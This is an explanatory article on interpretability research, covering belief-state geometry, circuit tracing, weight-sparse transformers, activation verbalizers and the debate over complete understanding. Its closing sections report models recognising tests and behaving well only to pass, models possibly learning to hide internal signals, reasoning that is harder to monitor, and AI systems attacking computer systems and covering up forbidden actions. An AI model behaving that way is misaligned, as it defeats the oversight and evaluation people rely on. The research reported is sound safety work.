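| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After either "1, 0" or "0, 1", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The observer still has to distinguish the two cases, because the symbol after next is certain to be 0 only after "0, 1".

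Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, whose corners stand for certainty. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, calculated the belief states for a less regular source with three hidden states. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The researchers then trained a transformer on text from this source and examined its residual stream, the list of numbers to which each layer adds its results. They found the fractal in two of the stream's 64 dimensions.

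They found the fractal with a linear regression from activations to belief states, which is a kind of probe. Two checks suggest that the regression did not impose the shape. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, and when they fitted it on 20% of the inputs, the fractal still appeared in the other 80%. For another source, with 36 belief states, the geometry appeared only when they combined all the layers. Distances between the combined activations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) but matched differences in next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). The model had therefore kept information about later symbols, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

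This shape does not follow from the task alone. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Accurate prediction requires the information in the belief states, but it took experiments to show that training stores this information in a linearly readable form.

*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of source to derive parts of the mechanism. At each step, the source moves from its current hidden state to each of the other two with probability x, so the relevance of evidence about the current state is multiplied by 1 − 3x. For x = 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and a trained one-layer transformer's attention to earlier symbols did shrink by about that factor with each step back.

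If x is above 1/3, the factor is negative, because a source that was just in one state has probably left it. Attention weights cannot be negative, so producing the alternating pattern takes two attention heads, one that adds evidence and one that subtracts it. In experiments, transformers with one head did worse on such sources, while those with two learned the expected pattern. Piotrowski and colleagues had noticed how attention decays before they derived the formula, so the need for a second head is the more impressive result. They could not derive what the layer after attention does. The match was close when each hidden state produced its own characteristic symbol between 20% and 60% of the time, and it gradually worsened outside that range.

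### Counting dimensions before training

Calculations of this kind can also predict the dimensionality of the activations. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the combined output of five independent sources, each with a three-dimensional hidden state. At each step the model saw one of 432 labels, and nothing indicated that each label stood for five separate symbols. Tracking every combination of hidden states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but tracking each source separately takes only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, 11 dimensions contained 95% of the variance in the activations.

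When some of the labels were replaced with random ones, separate tracking lost useful information. The models still went down to about ten dimensions early in training and added more only later. Recurrent networks gave broadly similar results, though larger ones matched less closely.

The same reasoning works for sources that influence each other. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, trained transformers on simulated agents that pass messages round a circle. For five agents, a joint description needs 124 dimensions to cover 95% of the variance, about 11 times as many as separate descriptions. The transformers were within one dimension of the smaller number. In a pair of interacting agents, replacing the part of the activations that represented one agent moved the output about 98% of the way to the calculated result, so the model was using this information. The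 replacements worked less well for some other processes.

Ehrlich and colleagues also calculated that hiding one agent's actions from the model should raise the number of dimensions from 8 to about 22. The number rose in all ten comparisons, but both averages were higher than predicted, at 16 and 27.

In all these experiments, the researchers wrote the source themselves. Nobody can write down the source of ordinary English or calculate its belief states. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for similar shapes in Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion weights, without knowing which to expect. Of 13 groups of features that seemed to form triangles or pyramids, five passed a test of whether the position inside the shape predicted the next word better than any single feature did. Only one of the five also did well when Levinson deliberately changed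 the activations. It scored 0.42, but a randomly assembled group scored 0.36. This is very weak evidence that large models represent belief states in this way.

### Why months form a circle

Theorists can't fully describe the process that generates English text, but they can count its words. Researchers had found that language models represent the twelve months on a circle and years along a curved line. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derived both shapes from how often words occur near each other.

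They began with word embedding models, which are much simpler than chatbots and learn a list of numbers for each word. Earlier work had shown that such a model learns from a table of scores. If Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ are how often each occurs at all, the score is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

A word pair's score is zero when the two words occur together as often as they would by chance. With enough dimensions, the model learns a vector for each word such that the dot product of two words' vectors equals the pair's score.

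Suppose each season has a score of 1.5 with itself, 1 with its two neighbours and 0.5 with the opposite season. Shifting the vectors so that they average zero lowers every score by 1, to 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Each vector then has length √0.5, or about 0.71, with neighbouring seasons at right angles and opposite seasons pointing in opposite directions. This places the four seasons evenly around a circle. They form a circle because the scores depend only on how far apart two seasons are in the year.

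Real counts for the months have almost the same symmetry. Years have it too, but they do not wrap round, so they form an open curve with ripples. Karkada and colleagues calculated this curve as well, and their curves fitted both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models. The proof covers only the embedding models, and the formulas contain one adjustable number, which sets how quickly the scores fall with distance.

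The circle of months remained even when researchers removed every sentence in which two months occur together. Many other words, such as those for weather and holidays, also depend on the time of year, and how often they occur with each month is enough to determine that month's place on the circle. A prediction based only on how often months occur with each other would have missed this.

Representing the months as points on a circle could help a model work out which month comes five months after November. But the circle does not show how the model does this, because the Clock and the Pizza, the two proposed methods for modular addition, both start with numbers on a circle.

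### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that such results are the beginnings of a theory. They call it learning mechanics, because it would describe how training moves a network's weights much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. They give five lines of evidence:

- Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear ones.
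- Calculations often become easier when a network is infinitely wide or deep, and the results can still be informative about real ones.
- Some overall quantities follow simple laws. For instance, a model's error falls as a power of its size, the amount of data and the amount of computation.
- Theorists can predict how some settings should change with others. With the right scaling, the best learning rate for a narrow network is also nearly the best for a wide one.
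- Networks with different layouts and training data often behave alike or develop similar activations.

One of the simple laws concerns the curvature of the error, which measures how steeply the error rises as the weights move away from the bottom of a valley. When a network is trained on all the data at once with learning rate η, the largest curvature tends to rise to about 2/η (200 for a learning rate of 0.01) and stay there. In a valley with curvature c, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, the steps overshoot by more each time, which pushes the weights towards flatter regions. Theorists have a good explanation of why the curvature stops near 2/η, but not yet of why it rises in realistic networks.

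Most of these results are about averages over many weights or examples. Simon and colleagues use averages deliberately, because a theory that kept every detail would be as hard to understand as the network. They compare learning mechanics to physics and the study of individual mechanisms to biology. They think learning mechanics will be too low-level to explain what a particular circuit means, but that it could explain how circuits form during training. It could also test assumptions made by researchers who look for circuits, such as that features are directions in the activations or that a behaviour depends on a small part of the network. Those researchers, in turn, supply findings for the theory to explain, such as the circle of months.

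There is no general solution for deep networks that are nonlinear both in their inputs and in how they learn. No one can reliably calculate, before training, how fast a realistic model's error will fall as the model grows. Simon and colleagues expect the programme to take considerable time to build up to large language models.

### What the recipe fixes and what the seed changes

Without the seed, theorists can predict only what is the same for nearly every seed. The equations for linear networks separate these properties from those that depend on the seed. If the two-weight network y = b·a·x is trained to output 6x, the equations above apply with s = 6, so the product ab almost always ends at 6. But a² − b² keeps its initial value throughout training, because a·da/dt and b·db/dt are equal.

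The task therefore fixes the product of the two weights, and their starting values fix the difference between their squares. Weights of 2 and 3 give a difference of −5, while weights of 1 and 6 give −35, so training cannot reach both from the same start. If the starting weights are tiny, the difference is close to zero, so every trained network must end with both weights near 2.45 or both near −2.45.

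Even then, the hidden units can differ. The table shows two possible hidden layers for the network that learned about two items:

| | Network A: unit 1, unit 2 | Network B: unit 1, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Item one | 1.41, 0.71 | 0.50, 1.50 |
| Item two | 1.41, −0.71 | 1.50, 0.50 |

Both layers can result from small starting weights, and both lead to the right outputs. In network A, unit 1 responds equally to both items and unit 2 tells them apart. In network B, each unit responds more strongly to one item. But the distance between the two items is 1.41 in both networks. A theorist can calculate this distance from the data without knowing the seed, but can't predict how unit 1 will respond.

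The size of the network's starting output also affects what the hidden layer learns. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When they multiplied its output by 0.1, the hidden weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. When they multiplied it by 30, the error still fell but the hidden weights hardly moved. Without this multiplier, a description of the training procedure isn't enough to predict whether the hidden layer will learn anything about the task.

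Larger networks also have much in common. Simon and colleagues describe image generators with different layouts that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. Activations are often similar across seeds, widths and layouts, and the activations of language and vision models become more alike as the language models improve. Sometimes individual units in one network match units in another. One reason may be that a ReLU acts on each unit separately, so a ReLU network cannot freely mix its units as a linear network can.

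The similarity between networks trained on the same task depends on the measure used, and no measure is standard. In modular addition, the task did not determine even the overall shape of the representation, since only about a third of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers used circles.

### What one network does with one input

One objection is that the task and training procedure explain why networks of a certain kind arise, but not what a particular network does with a particular input. Lillicrap and Kording accept this objection for networks that recognise images or play Go.

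The objection holds for only some networks. The equations for the two items give the output for each input at every moment of training. The belief states for a source with known rules give the ideal prediction after any text, and a well-trained model comes close to it. In both cases, someone could write down everything that mattered about the data. Nobody can do this for photographs, so a researcher who wants to know how a classifier will label one has to run the classifier.

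Even when the task and training procedure contain the explanation, people may find it only after looking inside the network. Wang and colleagues suspect that dropout during training produced the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but they suggested this only after ablations had revealed the heads. The task and training procedure also do not show which sentences will lead GPT-2 small to choose the wrong name.

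A question that is very hard to answer from the weights can sometimes be answered from the training data. In the experiment with the language model that produces gibberish after a keyword, anyone who searched the training examples for gibberish would find the keyword next to it, but someone with only overall statistics about them could easily miss the keyword.

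## How far are large language models understood by these standards?

By late 2026, nobody could fully explain how a large language model works. Researchers could trace part of how a model reaches a particular answer, explain a few simple behaviours of small models trained to be readable, and translate activations into text. These results cover very different amounts of a model.

### Tracing one answer

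A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a diagram of which units affect which is hard to read. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for more readable parts by training a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's multilayer perceptrons. Its parts, called features, each take input from one layer and can add to the output of the perceptrons in that layer and every later one. As in a sparse autoencoder, training keeps the number of active features small, but a transcoder is trained to reproduce what the perceptrons compute rather than to reconstruct a layer's activations.

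The largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on average for each token (a word or part of a word). The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

Substituting the transcoder for the perceptrons gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so very easy cases did not inflate the score.

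A replacement that agrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to it, so Ameisen and colleagues corrected the replacement separately for each prompt. If a perceptron outputs 10 and the features supply only 8, they add an error term of 2. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but only because they added whatever was missing. The error term remains unexplained and will be different on another prompt.

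An attribution graph shows how the parts of this corrected replacement affect each other. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The strength of a connection is the source node's activation multiplied by the weight between the two nodes, and the strengths of all the connections into a feature add up to its total input.

A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They rescale the connections into each node so that their sizes add up to 1, multiply the strengths along every path to the output, and add up the paths to get each node's influence. Then they keep the most influential nodes and connections. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes still in the graph. For one prompt, the scores were:

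| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (the default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A graph that a person can take in at a glance therefore leaves out a good deal, even of what the features do explain.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for "calc: 36+59=" has several parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which favours answers ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, and some of their features respond to sums of about 92. Together, the last digit and the rough size favour 95.

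One can work out without running the model why it has the feature for the pair of digits. A feature adds a contribution from each of the two numbers and becomes active if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a single feature were active only when the sum is 5. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would both pass the threshold. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so together they add up to the same amount, and at least one of them must pass the threshold too. The feature would then also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. So no feature can recognise a sum directly from the two numbers, and the model needs a step in between.

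To check the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the activations in one group of features in the original model, kept attention fixed, and recorded the effects on the other groups and the answer. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the path for the last digit but left the estimate of size mostly intact, as the graph implied. The model then confidently answered 98, which ends in the same digit as 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but it gave 91. The graph therefore correctly showed which path would be affected but did not reliably predict the new answer.

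Ameisen and colleagues went beyond one addition prompt and ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that most direct connections between the features involved fitted the same pattern. Outside such a narrow task, the connections are much harder to interpret, because two features can have a large weight between them even if they are never active together.

The addition example also shows how easily a feature can be mislabeled. Based on examples from ordinary text, the researchers thought the feature for 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5". The complete table of sums showed that it did not activate for other pairs whose sums end in 5. Nobody can draw up a complete table for a feature related to refusing requests, so its label cannot be checked this way.

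### What the graphs miss

Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph cannot explain why the model attended to one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B beside 1945, but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another example, someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but nearly all the nodes for the garbled words were error terms, so nobody could trace the refusal to its source.

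The graphs also omit inactive features, although an answer can depend on a feature being inactive. For example, Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress. The researchers had to compare prompts about known and unknown people to find such features.

Only about 25% of prompts yielded satisfying insight, according to *Circuit Tracing*, Knowledge Atlas' summary of the work. The researchers themselves judged what counted as satisfying, and they chose their published examples partly because attention mattered little in them. The examples show what the method can do, but they are not a representative sample of the model's computation.

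Broader checks gave mixed results. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature, where 1 would mean identical rankings. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers. Their tests of individual graphs were also lenient, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Others can repeat such tests on models with public weights, using the software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

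A small part of a model may be enough to reproduce its top answer but not the rest of its prediction. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimated which part of a model, at a given size, best reproduces the model's full output for an input. In a variety of models, a small part, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This shows how small the part can be, but not what it computes.

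### Training a model to have few connections

Leo Gao, Achyuta Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid the need for a replacement by training models that are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each layer's tables and sets the others to zero. It starts with all the weights and gradually reduces the number it keeps. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remains. A unit with only a few connections cannot easily share a concept with many other units, so this constraint favors keeping each concept in one place.

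The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. During the search, they held every part outside the circuit at its average value over the training data. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with the same overall loss on Python code. Removing only the circuit's parts severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for these tasks.

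The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the place where the closing mark belongs. These components have 41 connections in total, and the explanation does not cover the other 32.

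The circuit for closing lists gives the best evidence of understanding. In Python, a list inside a list ends with two square brackets instead of one. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. The circuit should therefore predict one closing bracket for a long nested list that needs two. Leo Gao and colleagues found that the full model did make this mistake on long lists.

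This is the kind of prediction Feynman's criterion requires, because it comes from the mechanism and concerns inputs nobody had tried. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, so they may use the same method, but this evidence is only indirect.

Each of these claims is about a single behaviour. The team chose three tasks because they looked simple and interpreted the circuits for them by hand, which took a researcher about a day per task. Some units in the circuits also respond to other things in the training data.

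Making models readable this way greatly reduces their capability. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number fixed makes the model worse at predicting code. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both its predictions and its readability, but such models are extremely inefficient to train and run. Leo Gao and colleagues have not got past tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing readability, and they think these models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

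They have therefore begun to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer, and penalise the sparse model if switching between them partway through a run changes the dense model's output. The results are preliminary, and the sparse model, like a transcoder, may not compute the output in the same way as the original.

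### How many weights have a readable purpose?

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description could cover everything a weight does. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a body of text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs to pick out such places.

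Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the model's error by 0.010. If restoring it only at the places the program picks out removes 0.008 of that, the program accounts for 80% of the weight's effect. If restoring it everywhere else removes only 0.001, the other places account for 10%. To pass, a program must score at least 75% on the first figure and at most 25% on the second, and it may pick out no more than half of all places. Without the last two conditions, a program that picked out everything would pass.

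They drew random samples of nonzero weights from the perceptrons of four small models and tested the best program for each weight on ten further sets of text:

| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python by Leo Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

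Because the samples were random, these figures give evidence about a model's perceptrons as a whole, which a hand-picked circuit cannot provide. Sparse models did clearly better, but even in the best one, most of the nonzero weights had no reliable description. The pass rate depends on how strict the test is, since 35% of that model's weights passed on a single new set of text. Weights with a large effect passed more often, with about a quarter of them passing in the sparse models. The descriptions also cover only *when* a weight matters, so someone could know that a weight matters after words for speaking, such as "shouted", without knowing what it contributes there.

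Dense models might be more readable if researchers divided the weights differently. Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights into a sum of learned components, in the hope that each serves one purpose. A weight of 5, for instance, might be the sum of a 3 that helps with one behaviour and a 2 that helps with another. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that such components may reflect what the decomposition was trained to produce rather than how the model computes, a problem sparse autoencoders also have.

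Other researchers doubt that dense models are as hard to interpret as these figures suggest. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when the company Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of unit activations in a language model's perceptrons, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Goodfire also found that most units were active in one kind of context for one reason, and that automatically written descriptions could predict their activity. These results are compatible with the figures for single weights, because a unit can have a clear meaning even if many of the weights into it have none. If they hold for other models, researchers may have less need to replace units with learned features.

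### Translating activations into text

A different approach is to have a language model describe the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. They train one, the verbalizer, to describe a list of activations in ordinary language, and the other, the reconstructor, to work out the activations from that description alone. The pair scores better when the reconstruction is closer to the original activations.

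A good score shows that the description carries information about the activations, but not that it is true. If the verbalizer wrote "Tuesday" whenever the activations concerned sport, the reconstructor could learn this code and still recover them. Nothing in the training rewards truth directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked the descriptions in other ways:

- They measured how much correct information the descriptions contained, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. The amount grew during training in all three Claude models they tested.
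- They compared particular descriptions with the results of other methods, including changes to the prompt.
- They gave the tool to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not write this down.

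*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the verbalizer can make up thoughts the model never had, and that nobody can trace a statement back to the part of the activations that prompted it. Success with the agents does not answer this objection, because a tool can supply useful leads even if some are false. Each description also covers only the activations at one point in one text. Like a probe's output, it may correctly identify what information is present without showing how the model computed that information or whether the model uses it.

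In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a simpler tool, the J++ lens, whose readings are easier to trace. It reads concepts out of a layer by multiplying the layer's activations by a fixed table of numbers, so anyone can calculate how much each activation contributed to a reading. To build the table, they measure how small changes in the layer's activations affect later ones, then average over many places in text, mostly leaving out groups of places that give poor readings. In early tests, the lens revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than previous versions did.

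### The results against the standards

No one result meets all the standards, and the one that comes closest concerns a small model:

| Result | What it covers | Does it predict new cases? | Does it give causes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The graph for 36 + 59 | One prompt, with support from 10,000 sums | It predicts which path a change affects, but not always the new answer | In part, without the causes of attention |
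| The circuit for closing lists | One behaviour of a small sparse model | Yes, including a mistake | Yes, for that behaviour |
| Descriptions of single weights | A random sample from the perceptrons of a small model | Only where a weight will matter | Only that the weight has an effect |
| A description of activations | One point in one text | Not by itself | No |

### Is complete understanding still the right goal?

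Researchers disagree about how to respond to these results. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues argued that more of the researchers who share their aim of making advanced AI go well should take a practical approach and judge their progress by measurable tasks. They see complete reverse-engineering as one bet among several and did not call for an end to it. In their main example, a team at Anthropic learned something important about Claude Sonnet 4.5 while understanding very little of the model. It had shown no misaligned behaviour in some of Anthropic's tests, but it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass. By comparing just two prompts, the team found a direction in the activations associated with this awareness. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

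The subtraction changed the model as intended, without an explanation of the mechanism. But it could also have altered something else that affects behaviour, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues acknowledge that such side effects are difficult to rule out.

They also report being disappointed with sparse autoencoders, which they studied for much of 2024. Their autoencoders reproduced activations more and more accurately, but the researchers could not tell how useful a given improvement was. They had expected probes built on the resulting features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly not the case. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person.

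The tasks they recommend can test understanding as well as usefulness. One is to find a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. Another is to work out the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. These tasks are close to Feynman's criterion, so much of the disagreement is about how much of a model one needs to explain before the predictions are useful.

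In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the aim of complete understanding. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can mislead, whereas a proper debugger may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future systems to be very different from today's, so a method that works for unknown reasons could stop working without warning. Some evidence suggests that explanations can carry over between models. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size, even when different components carried it out.

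On the strictest tests that Gao and his colleagues can think of, every existing method scores zero, so they have to measure progress with weaker ones. Gao also acknowledges that randomly chosen units and connections in the sparse models are much less readable than those in the published circuits. His next goal is a fully readable counterpart of GPT-1, a language model from 2018, which he hopes would show how to build a readable GPT-2.

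One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail in a large model, and that answering even a single question with certainty would not be much easier, because hidden structure anywhere in the model might invalidate the answer. This is a strong argument against certainty. For the model that produces gibberish after a keyword, for example, an explanation of ordinary behaviour could be correct and still miss the keyword. The argument is weaker against explanations that are merely much more reliable than today's, though the same reader thought that backup heads and heads that work against the right answer make even those hard to get. ARC's failure to explain the accuracy of a network with 432 weights also suggests that starting with small networks does not make the problem easy, at least when nobody has trained them to be readable.

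The practical approach also has a weakness. Another reader of Gao's post pointed out that if developers use a signal from inside a model to correct it, training may teach the model to hide the signal. Someone who understands what causes the behaviour could remove the cause instead. A reader of Nanda, Engels and colleagues objected that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work in advance by its uses within ten years. Others replied that most progress comes in small steps. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a middle position. It agrees that research needs to be tested on real behaviour but holds that both visions miss something important.

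Lindsey's update of December 2026 adds reasons that were less pressing a year earlier. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators needed to find out what had led to particular decisions.

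Lindsey reports that explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, but that translating activations into text is proving workable. Anthropic now uses such tools as the basis for some of its monitors on deployed models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be its main defence.
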